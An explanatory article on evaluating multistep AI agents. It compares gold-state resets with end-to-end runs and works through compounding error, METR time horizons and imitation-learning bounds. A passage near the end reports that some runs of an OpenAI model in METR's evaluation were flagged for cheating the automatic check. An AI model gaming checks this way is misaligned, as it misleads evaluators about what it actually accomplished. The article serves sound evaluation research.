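# Gold-state resets and end-to-end runs in the evaluation of multistep agents

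## What is a gold-state reset, and what is an end-to-end run?

Gold-state resets and end-to-end runs are two ways of testing AI agents, which are systems that act in an environment over many steps to complete a task, such as fixing bugs in a program, filling in forms on a website or moving objects with a robot arm. With gold-state resets, the evaluator gives the agent a correct intermediate state before each step, regardless of what the agent did on the previous step. In an end-to-end run, the agent starts at the beginning and each later step continues from the results of its earlier ones, including any mistakes. The same agent can score well with one method and badly with the other, so readers need to know which method produced a score.

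Suppose an office wants an agent to record a supplier's invoice. The job has four steps: download the invoice, extract the total, convert it from euros to dollars, and enter the result in the ledger. The invoice lists €1,000 for goods, €200 of tax and a total of €1,200. The office uses a rate of $1.10 to the euro, so the correct ledger entry is $1,320.

A step is one scored unit of work, and the evaluator chooses its size. Downloading the invoice may take the agent a dozen clicks (open the mail, search for the supplier, save the attachment), and an evaluator could score every click or only the saved file. The saved file is a milestone, an intermediate result that the evaluator assumes every run will reach, often many actions after the previous one. The number of steps is the task's horizon. In this example the horizon is four, or perhaps forty if the evaluator counts clicks.

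The environment state is everything outside the agent that its actions change, such as the files in a folder, an open web page or a ledger. The history is the record of earlier observations, actions and reasoning that the agent carries into its next step. For an agent built on a language model, the history is mostly text in the prompt. The history can disagree with the environment state. For example, a colleague might correct a figure in the agent's working file while the agent's history still contains the incorrect "total: €1,000".

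A "gold state" is an intermediate state that the evaluator prepares from a reference solution or an expert's demonstration, such as a folder that already holds the right invoice and a note with the figure €1,200. An "own state" is one the agent reached by its own actions.

### One mistake, two records

Suppose that at step two the agent reads the line for goods instead of the total and writes down €1,000. It does everything else competently.

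| Step | Correct result | With gold-state resets | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the invoice | The right file | The right file: pass | The right file: pass |
| Extract the total | €1,200 | €1,000: fail | €1,000: fail |
| Convert the currency | $1,320 | Starts from €1,200, gets $1,320: pass | Starts from €1,000, gets $1,100 |
| Enter it in the ledger | An entry of $1,320 | Starts from $1,320, enters it: pass | Enters $1,100 |
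| Evaluator's record | | Three steps out of four | Task failed |

Both records are accurate. An evaluator who resets the agent learns that it has trouble reading invoices but can convert and book a correct amount, while one who lets it run learns that the books are off by $220. In that run, one wrong figure made two later results wrong. This is a small example of compounding error, in which failures accumulate over a run because earlier mistakes affect later steps.

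The conversion in the right-hand column is hard to score because the agent multiplied correctly. Whether it passes depends on whether the evaluator compares the answer with $1,320 or with 1.10 times the figure the agent was working from. One way to avoid this problem is fail-stop scoring, which ends the run at the first failed step and gives no credit for the steps after it. The invoice run would then get credit for one step out of four. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents over successive rounds of changing requirements, uses this rule for its main score. Shen, Chen and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps working after a failure shows two abilities at once, preserving a sound codebase and repairing a broken one, and they wanted to measure the first.

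A drawback of fail-stop scoring is that it gives no credit for recovery, which means returning after a mistake to a state from which the agent can still complete the task. An agent that noticed at step three that €1,000 did not match the amount at the bottom of the invoice, and went back to fix it, would get no credit for the correction. Shen and colleagues concede that their rule may underrate agents that can recover.

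All of this assumes that the check at step two catches the mistake. Suppose the evaluator only checks that the agent has recorded a euro amount that appears on the invoice. Then €1,000 passes. This is a silent error, a mistake that passes the check at its own step and does harm later. The end-to-end run still produces a wrong ledger, which the final check catches. In the reset evaluation, the evaluator routinely replaces €1,000 with €1,200, the last two steps go well, and the agent scores four out of four. A reset evaluation therefore depends much more on the quality of its step checks than an end-to-end run does.

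### Teacher forcing

The idea of correcting a system's past before testing its next move predates AI agents. In machine learning it is called teacher forcing, and it began as a way to train models that produce sequences, such as sentences. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) credits the term to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989).

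The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it with a translation into French whose correct output is "Ils regardent." A sequence model treats the probability of those three pieces (two words and a full stop) as a product:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

Each factor is the probability of the next piece given the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the pieces to the right of the bar are always the correct ones, so the model has to predict "regardent" after "Ils" even if its own first guess was "Elle". After training, the model's own output goes to the right of the bar instead. Lamb and colleagues point out that small errors then compound, because the model's text drifts away from the sequences it saw in training. They call the first mode open loop and the second closed loop. Researchers in robotics and driving use the same terms for evaluation. Open-loop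 evaluation scores actions on recorded states, while in closed-loop evaluation the system's actions determine what it observes next.

In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) apply the older terms to agents that call software tools. In their "teacher-forcing" regime, they record which tool the agent picks, then put the benchmark's correct call into the agent's context in place of the agent's own. In their "free-running" regime, they put the agent's own call and reasoning into the context.

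The analogy is imperfect. When a model writes a sentence, an evaluator has only the model's history to correct. An agent also changes files, pages or the positions of objects, and the evaluator has to decide whether to correct those as well.

### Kinds of reset

That decision is one of several, and two evaluations can both use resets while differing on nearly all of them.

Evaluations differ first in how often they reset, and a mistake can affect more of the later work when resets are rarer. An evaluator can reset before every action, as Kher and colleagues do with each tool call. For their single-round score, Shen and colleagues reset before each round, which can contain many actions. Almost everyone resets between tasks, since even an end-to-end run starts from a state that somebody prepared. Whether a run counts as end-to-end therefore depends on which unit of work is being considered.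 If an agent finds and saves the invoice by its own dozen clicks and then gets a clean folder for step two, it has done the download end to end, but the evaluation of the whole job still uses resets.

Evaluations also differ in what they reset. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one program, includes three modes. In the first, the agent gets a correct codebase for each bug. In the second, it works on a codebase that contains its own earlier patches but starts a new conversation for each bug. In the third, it keeps both its patches and the transcript of its earlier work.

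*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the opposite mixture. It tests models on recorded phone screens, so the environment is always in the gold state. In its "semi-online" variant, however, the history contains the model's own action and reasoning for every step where that action matched the reference. For the other steps, it contains the reference action.

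*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that an evaluator fixes at every checkpoint: the environment state, the visible history, the information revealed and the budget. The last two are easy to overlook. An evaluator who starts the agent at step three with the instruction "convert €1,200 to dollars" has revealed that a conversion is needed, which an agent running from the start might have had to work out from the ledger. Some tests reveal much more. In one of the evaluations in *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents trained on video tutorials, the model receives the overall goal, a screenshot, the earlier actions and a low-level instruction for the step it is about to take. The budget can also differ, because the time and computation allowed for four separate tests may add up to more than a single run would get.

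Peng and colleagues also distinguish a full reset from a repair of the state the agent produced. In the invoice case, a repair would correct the one wrong figure and keep the agent's file names and notes, while a full reset would replace the agent's folder with the evaluator's. A repaired state still contains traces of how this agent works, some of which may cause it to make mistakes later.

### Replaying a recording and restoring a live environment

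A gold state can be a picture or a working system, and the difference is large.

In a replay, the evaluator shows the agent a recorded screenshot, notes the action it proposes and compares that with what the human demonstrator did. Nobody carries out the proposed action, and the next screenshot comes from the recording whether the agent was right or wrong. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pseudo-interaction", because no recording can cover every path an agent might take. Researchers working on graphical user interfaces (GUIs) often call a replay "offline" and a live run "online", as *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does.

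Restoring a live environment takes more setup. For the single-round score in EVOCODE-BENCH, the evaluation software applies the reference solution's changes for all earlier rounds to a real workspace, then gives it to the agent. The agent can then run commands, get an error message and try something else.

In the invoice example, a replay shows the agent an image of the document and takes its first answer, so an initial answer of €1,000 fails the step. With a restored folder, the agent can open the file, write down €1,000, add up the lines, see that the tax is missing and correct the figure before it submits the step, with no penalty for the initial error. Both tests stop errors from carrying over to later steps, but only the restored environment lets the agent correct an error within a step.

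### What the evaluator scores

In a replay, the evaluator has almost no choice but to score whether the agent's action matches the reference action, because the action has no consequences to inspect. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for reducing the image data that GUI agents process, credits a step only if both the type of action and its target or argument are correct. Qu and colleagues count a click as correct if it lands inside the box that annotators drew around the right button, and they require typed text to match exactly. An agent that uses a keyboard shortcut to reach the same screen fails the step.

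With a live environment, the evaluator can check the resulting state instead. Shen and colleagues run the agent's program and test what it does, not how the code is organised, so two different solutions can both pass. The remaining option is to score only the final outcome, for example by checking whether the ledger contains an entry of $1,320. Tang and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which evaluators look for a few critical states that any successful run must include and ignore the path between them.

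In principle, the choice of score is independent of the choice to reset. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), for instance, takes a snapshot of the codebase whenever an agent submits a piece of work and tests it separately, so each milestone gets a score while the agent continues from its own state. In practice, the two choices tend to change together. Kher and colleagues report the accuracy of tool choices under teacher forcing, but task success under free running, judged mainly by the final contents of a database. Subtracting one such score from the other measures the combined effect of the reset and the change in metric.

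### Why evaluators use each design

Much of the appeal of resets, at least for replays, is that they save money and time. Tang and colleagues estimate that a task in OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a live desktop computer, takes 10 to 20 steps of 10 to 30 seconds each. At that rate, running all the tasks in sequence would take 10 to 62 hours. Using parallel machines shortens the wait, but someone still has to run them. A replay needs no desktop. If the history also comes from the reference, the evaluator can score step four without waiting for the result of step three, and can score thousands of steps at once.

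Recordings also stay the same, while live websites change, show pop-up advertisements and require security checks. Tang and colleagues note that many tasks in Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, no longer work on the sites they came from. The snapshots still give every model the same test.

Resets also produce scores for late steps. If an agent extracts the right total in only half of its end-to-end runs, only half of those runs test its conversion on a correct figure, and even fewer test the ledger step on correct inputs. With resets, every trial tests every step on correct inputs. Resets can also allow finer scores. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) examines models that learn to annotate images by imitating recorded clicks. It measures the distance in pixels between each click and the true one when the model sees the true history.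 Once a model has departed from that history, there is often no true click to compare with.

Resets also help to locate a failure. Without resets, an auditor who finds $1,100 in the ledger at step four sees the error two steps after the agent made it. Kher and colleagues make teacher forcing their main regime for this reason, because they want to assess the component that shortlists tools for the agent without the effects of earlier wrong choices.

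Gold states require somebody to write a reference solution for every intermediate point and confirm that it works. An end-to-end run with an outcome check needs only a starting state and a way to recognise success, which is an advantage on tasks with many good routes to the goal.

The main reason to run an agent end to end, however, is that people use agents this way when nobody is supervising them. No one in the accounts office steps in between extraction and conversion to replace €1,000 with €1,200. Shen and colleagues considered restoring the reference state after each failure in their main score but decided against it, because the agent would then be building on work it had not done. Peng and colleagues distinguish deployment benchmarks, which test whether the complete system succeeds under realistic budgets and rules, from diagnostic benchmarks, which are used to find which controlled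 change explains its behaviour. An office deciding whether to let the agent work on its ledger unsupervised overnight needs the deployment test, while an engineer trying to fix the agent's invoice reading will make more progress with resets.

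## When do step success rates predict the success of a whole run?

An evaluator who has gold-state scores for every step may still want to know how often the agent would finish the job alone. For one outcome, a run with no errors at all, the scores can give an exact answer. The chain rule of probability splits the chance of such a run into one factor per step:

P(no errors in n steps) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(Cₙ | C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

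Cₖ means that step k goes right, so each factor is the chance that a step goes right given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose the accounts office's agent downloads the correct invoice 99% of the time. When every earlier step is correct, it extracts the total correctly 80% of the time, converts it correctly 97% of the time and books it correctly 98% of the time. The chance that all four steps go right is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 75%.

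The rule holds for any agent and any task. The assumptions come in with the usual shortcut, which is to give every step the same chance p, so that the product becomes pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and 20 steps, 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so about a third of runs are free of errors. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the horizon at which the success rate has dropped to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting a step right | Clean runs of 20 steps | Steps until half of runs have failed |
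|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long. They state that the formula assumes step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself, so any error fails the task. They treat the result as an illustration, and step accuracy did not stay constant in their experiments.

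### Up to the first departure

The first-deviation argument starts from the fact that every factor in the chain rule is conditional on a clean run so far, meaning one in which the agent has done what the reference solution does. The agent is in gold states throughout a clean run, so a gold-state test of step k measures the factor for that step. Multiplying the step scores for a task therefore gives the chance that the agent completes it without an error.

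The same argument shows where gold-state tests stop being informative. Once the agent departs from the reference path it is in its own states, and an evaluator who always resets never sees what it does there. Two agents that misread the invoice total equally often can have identical gold-state scores, even if one of them usually catches the mistake later and the other never does. (Imitation-learning theory does put worst-case bounds on what a departure can cost.)

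The argument also holds only if the histories match. An agent that reaches step 15 by itself has its own text from the previous 14 steps in its prompt, but after a reset to step 15, the prompt may contain somebody else's text or none. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, measured how much this can matter on a task much simpler than an agent's. A model gets a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and computes a chain of values, each from the one before. Zhao built every chain in two lengths, with the 24-step version being the first half of the 48-step version, and ran the open model Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 chains per experiment.

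The model did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In another experiment, runs with no errors in the first 18 steps had a 1.8% chance of at least one error in steps 19 to 24 in the short version and a 13.4% chance in the long one.

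Zhao then mimicked a gold-state reset by setting steps 25 to 48 as a new task that started from the true value at step 24. The error rate for each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of the short task. At those rates, all eight blocks of the full chain would succeed in roughly 70% to 90% of runs, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than about 40% of the full 48-step runs in that experiment were right throughout. Most of the harm seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt, though the reset also removed the model's own reasoning about the first half, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, a reset that shortens what the model has to read measures step success on an easier task. These were arithmetic problems, so the size of the gap may be different for agent tasks.

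Another condition is that any departure from the reference must be an error. Recorded tests break this condition when they fail an agent for a valid alternative action. The product of the step success rates then gives the chance of copying the demonstrator at every step, which can be far below the chance of completing the task. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that step scores of this kind only weakly predict success on live tasks.

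### Recovery

Multiplying the step success rates treats a run as failed at its first error. This is appropriate for estimating how many runs are error-free, but it leaves out runs that finish the job after an error, since agents sometimes notice a failing test or a strange total and fix the mistake.

A small model shows how much this can change. At any moment the work is either good or damaged. Each step taken on good work damages it with chance d, and each step taken on damaged work repairs it with chance r. If the work starts out good, the chance that it is good after n steps is

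gₙ = r/(d + r) + d/(d + r) × (1 − d − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this is the old product, (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the second term has nearly vanished by step 20 and the chance is 80%. About 36% of runs never suffer any damage, another 44% suffer some and repair it in time, and 20% end badly. Even fairly poor repair helps:

| Chance that a step repairs existing damage | 20-step runs that end in a good state |
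|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% |

Repair makes an even bigger difference in long runs. Without it, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs end well. With a 20% chance of repair, 80% still do, because damage and repair balance out and adding more steps no longer lowers the success rate. Gold-state tests can estimate the chance of damage, d, but not the chance of repair, r, because the evaluator never gives the agent damaged work.

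The model's assumption that all damage is repairable is optimistic, because an agent can't unsend an email and may not be able to restore a deleted file. If one in five damaging steps does permanent harm, then 1% of steps on good work are fatal and 4% are repairable. The success rate is then 70% at 20 steps and 36% at 100 steps. Success again declines exponentially with the number of steps, but the pace depends on the rate of fatal errors rather than the rate of all errors.

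### Tasks of unequal difficulty

An agent usually finds some of a benchmark's tasks much easier than others. Suppose it gets every step right on half of the tasks (p = 1) and 90% of steps right on the other half (p = 0.9). The average step rate is 95%, as before. At 20 steps, all the runs on the easy tasks succeed, along with 12% of the runs on the hard ones, so the overall success rate is 56%. The shortcut of raising the average step rate to the 20th power gives 36%, even though the agent never recovers from an error in this example. The shortcut is too low because it averages the step rates before raising them to a power, which never gives more than raising each rate to the power and then averaging. In this example the gap grows with the length of the task, and at 100 steps the true figure is 50% while the shortcut gives 0.6%.

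Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the agent appear to improve during a run, even though its chance of failure within each task is the same at every step. At the first step, 5% of runs fail. By step 20, most runs on hard tasks have already failed and nearly nine in ten of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so only 1.2% of the remaining runs fail at that step.

That 56% also appeared in the recovery table, in the row for a 5% repair chance, because both formulas reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ and so agree at every length. An evaluator who sees only how completion falls with length therefore can't distinguish an agent that repairs its mistakes from one that never does but finds half of its tasks trivial. Running each task several times would help, because the second agent would complete its easy tasks every time.

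### Silent errors

Recovery and differences in task difficulty both raise the completion rate above pⁿ, while silent errors lower it. Suppose an agent passes each check in a 20-step task 95% of the time, but 2% of those passes leave an undetected defect that ruins the final result. Then pⁿ is 36%, but the real success rate is (0.95 × 0.98)²⁰, or 24%.

These effects work in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. A completion rate near pⁿ is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and can't be recovered from.

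### Step averages and completion rates

An agent's completion rate would be lower than its average step score even if no mistake ever affected a later step, because completing a task requires every step to succeed. For example, an agent with a 95% step score and a 36% completion rate on 20-step tasks may be performing just as well late in its runs as at the start, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. The gap between the two numbers is therefore not enough to establish compounding error, although people often interpret it that way.

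The average step success rate doesn't determine the completion rate, even without recovery or silent errors. If every 20-step task has 19 steps that the agent always gets right and one that it always gets wrong, its average step score is 95% and it completes no tasks. If it gets every step right on 95% of tasks and fails every step of the other 5%, its average is still 95%, but it completes 95% of tasks. Completion rates between 0% and 95% are also possible with the same average.

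How steps after a mistake are scored also matters. Sinha and colleagues score an update as correct if it follows correctly from the previous state, even if that state was wrong, so a run with one early mistake can have a step score of 95% and a wrong answer.

A fairer comparison multiplies the gold-state step success rates within each task, then averages the products over tasks. With one independent trial per step, this average is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every step. It estimates how often end-to-end runs should be error-free, and the evaluator can compare it with the share that were, scored by the same checks. A difference between the two points to something that the reset changed, such as the history. If some runs complete the task despite failing a check, that is evidence that the agent recovered from errors or took alternative routes.

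### LeCun's argument

The best-known use of pⁿ in AI concerns text rather than agents. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues, in posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), that language models which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are "exponentially diverging". If each token has probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He thinks training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

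Few of the replies dispute the algebra. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A contributor to *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model reasoning in text can spot and correct a wrong answer it has written, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, treats it as an empirical question whether the assumption of independent, unrecoverable errors describes the systems people actually run, in which a verifier often checks the output.

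The two-state model partly supports the replies. LeCun's conclusion follows for errors that nothing later can undo, but if e is the rate of only those errors, the decline may be too slow to matter for a given task. A model can usually correct a wrong word in a draft, while an agent often can't reverse a money transfer.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that (1 − r)ⁿ also fit poorly on long mechanical problems. They gave three models eight kinds of task, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, using about 200,000 prompts, and found that errors at different positions seemed to be correlated. They propose that small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text that each new token depends on, build up until they cross a threshold. This gives a two-parameter curve on which accuracy stays close to 100% for short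 problems and then falls, eventually as a power of the length rather than exponentially. The curve fit most of the data, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed outright in one. On such a curve, a near-perfect score on short problems is little help in predicting the length at which accuracy starts to fall.

### METR's time horizons and the half-life

For agents, most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. The horizon does not measure how many steps the agent takes or how long it runs. To estimate it, METR times people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent several times per task, fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm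 of human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, which gives a simpler curve that fits METR's first results about as well. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, for a run that has not yet failed, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives pⁿ again, with n counting minutes instead of steps. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

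The model predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data set, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the attempt fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering. Human performance declined more slowly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give about 6%.

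Ord asked for a formal statistical test, and Hamilton (2026) provided one in a January blog post by fitting a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k was below 1, with recent models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that agents that survive the start of a task become less likely to fail. Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

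The difference is large when a task requires high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon is about 100 seconds of human work with a constant hazard and about six seconds with k = 0.6. Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

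### Does the failure rate fall within a task?

Unequal tasks could produce the same pattern with no improvement, as in the 56% example. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and there is good evidence that METR's tasks are unequal. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined every set of repeated runs of one model on one task. If the time a human needs for a task determined the chance of success and runs were independent, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of those sets, but they did so in 83%.

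Zhao shows that this leaves Hamilton's result open to more than one explanation. A Weibull curve with k below 1 can come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if those rates differ between tasks, or from tasks whose failure rates rise. The fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within a task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant failure rate and varied the difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53, slightly below the value of about 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

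Repeated runs can test whether the failure rate is constant within each task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If it is, two separate attempts at a one-hour version of a task carry the same total risk of failure as one attempt at a two-hour version. The share of one-hour tasks that an agent solves in both of two attempts should then equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves in a single attempt, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the strongest models did worse on the longer tasks than a constant rate would imply. This was true of all five in METR's first data release and nine of ten in the second, which suggests that the failure rate rises with length, the opposite of Hamilton's reading.

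I would not put much weight on the reversal yet, and neither does Zhao.

The result depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, the result held for three of the five models in the first release and none of the ten in the second. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the larger suite, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change their doubling rate.

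The time a task takes a human is also an inconsistent substitute for the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones.

Runs that pass METR's automatic check without doing the task properly are the counterpart of silent errors here. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which it detected cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The second figure is far above 16 hours, the point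 beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable.

Even with perfect timings and perfect checks, Zhao's test would still depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the beginning, the results look the same as if agents got worse along the way. The assumption was false for the number chains, where the model made more errors on the same early steps when the task was longer. It is not yet known whether it holds for agent tasks. Zhao suggests building short and long versions of tasks with the same beginning, and recording at a fixed checkpoint whether each run is still correct.

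## How fast can errors compound, according to imitation-learning theory?

Multiplying gold-state scores gives the chance of a run with no mistakes, but not how much an agent loses after its first mistake. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of systems that learn a task from an expert's demonstrations, have proved limits on that loss.

The simplest method in the field is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task many times, and a model learns from the recordings to predict the expert's action in each state. The trained model is called a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any state. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from a human player's screenshots and steering angles. It predicted the player's steering almost as well on new recordings as on its training data, but it drove off the road three or four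 times per lap, however much data it had. Each small steering error moved the car away from the centre of the road, to positions where the images looked unlike those in the recordings and the next prediction was likely to be worse.

The theory compares a policy's error on expert states with its rollout regret. The error is the share of steps in the expert's own runs at which the policy would choose a different action from the expert's. Replaying recordings of those runs and scoring matching actions measures the same thing, so a gold-state score of 99% is an error of 1%. The regret is the expert's average total reward minus the policy's when the policy runs by itself, which is how far the policy's end-to-end score falls short of the expert's. An evaluator with only gold-state scores wants to know how large the regret can be for a given error.

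### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classical result on how fast errors can compound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let H be the number of steps in the task, and let e be the learner's average error rate over those steps, measured on states the expert visits. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and each step is worth one point.

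Until its first mistake, the policy is in the expert's states, so its gold-state error rates apply. These rates add up to eH over the run, so the chance of making at least one mistake is at most eH. In the worst case, the policy loses every remaining point after the mistake, which is at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most eH × H = eH², and it can't exceed H, the total number of points.

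The bound overstates the loss somewhat, because a late mistake leaves few steps to spoil. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a finer count for independent errors. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 points. With an error of 1% per step, the expected losses are:

| Steps | If a mistake costs only its own step | If a mistake costs all remaining steps | Bound eH² |
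|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 | 100 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 doubles the loss in the second column and nearly quadruples it in the third. Bagnell suggests reading H as how long one mistake can affect later steps, which may be much shorter than the task. If every mistake stops having an effect within five steps, a run of 1,000 steps loses at most about five points per mistake.

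The bound also grows with the square of H only if points are counted at every step. A pass-or-fail task is worth one point in total, so a mistake can lose at most one point and the bound is eH. For 20 steps at 99% success each, that allows up to 20% of runs to fail, close to the 18% from multiplying the step success rates. The classical bound therefore adds little to that calculation for pass-or-fail tasks. It matters more for scores that accumulate, such as distance driven or the number of correct entries in a ledger.

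### A three-state example

Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state example in which a policy comes close to the bound. Janson (2024) works through a version of it in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a set of Harvard lecture slides.

The agent starts in state 0. One action leads to state 1, where the agent can stay and earn a point per step, and the other leads to state 2, where it earns nothing. The expert always goes to state 1 and earns H − 1 points. The learner copies the expert perfectly in state 1, but in state 0 it takes the wrong action with probability eH. In state 2 it keeps choosing an action that earns nothing. The expert would act differently there, but it never visits state 2, so the recordings contain no example.

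With 20 steps and an average error of 1%, the learner goes wrong at the first step in 20% of runs. It is right at the other 19 steps of the expert's run, so its average gold-state score is 99%. In its own runs, it loses all 19 points 20% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 3.8 points, compared with the bound of 4. At 40 steps, a learner with the same 99% score has an expected loss of 15.6 points out of 39.

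Suppose a second learner makes the same mistake at the start just as often but returns from state 2 to state 1 in one step. Its expected loss over 20 steps is 0.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the first learner. The two learners have identical gold-state scores, like the two invoice agents in the previous section.

An older example comes from a sequence-prediction problem that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, attribute to Kääriäinen. Under what amounts to teacher forcing, a model errs with probability e. When it has to use its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

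T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e

The formula describes a chain in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to cancel the first. At an error rate of 1%, a sequence of 100 outputs has about 29 mistakes, compared with one mistake under teacher forcing.

### DAgger and recoverability

One remedy for recordings that lack the states where the learner ends up is to record what the expert would do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this. The first policy learns from the expert's runs. That policy then takes control, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action, though the policy's own action is the one carried out. The labelled states join the data set, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, DAgger quickly cut failures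 per lap to nearly zero with as many expert examples as behaviour cloning had used.

DAgger's guarantee depends on the recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most that one mistake can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Despite its name, a small μ means that mistakes are easy to recover from. In the invoice example from the first section, a wrong figure in a draft does little harm, because a competent accountant corrects it in one step. Paying the wrong supplier may do harm that nothing later in the task can reduce.

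The proof compares a series of imaginary runs. In the first, the expert takes every step. In each later run, the learner takes one more step before the expert takes over, until the learner takes every step. Each run therefore differs from the one before by one learner action, taken in a state the learner has reached. If that action matches the expert's, nothing changes; otherwise, the loss is at most μ. Over H steps, the total loss is at most μHe.

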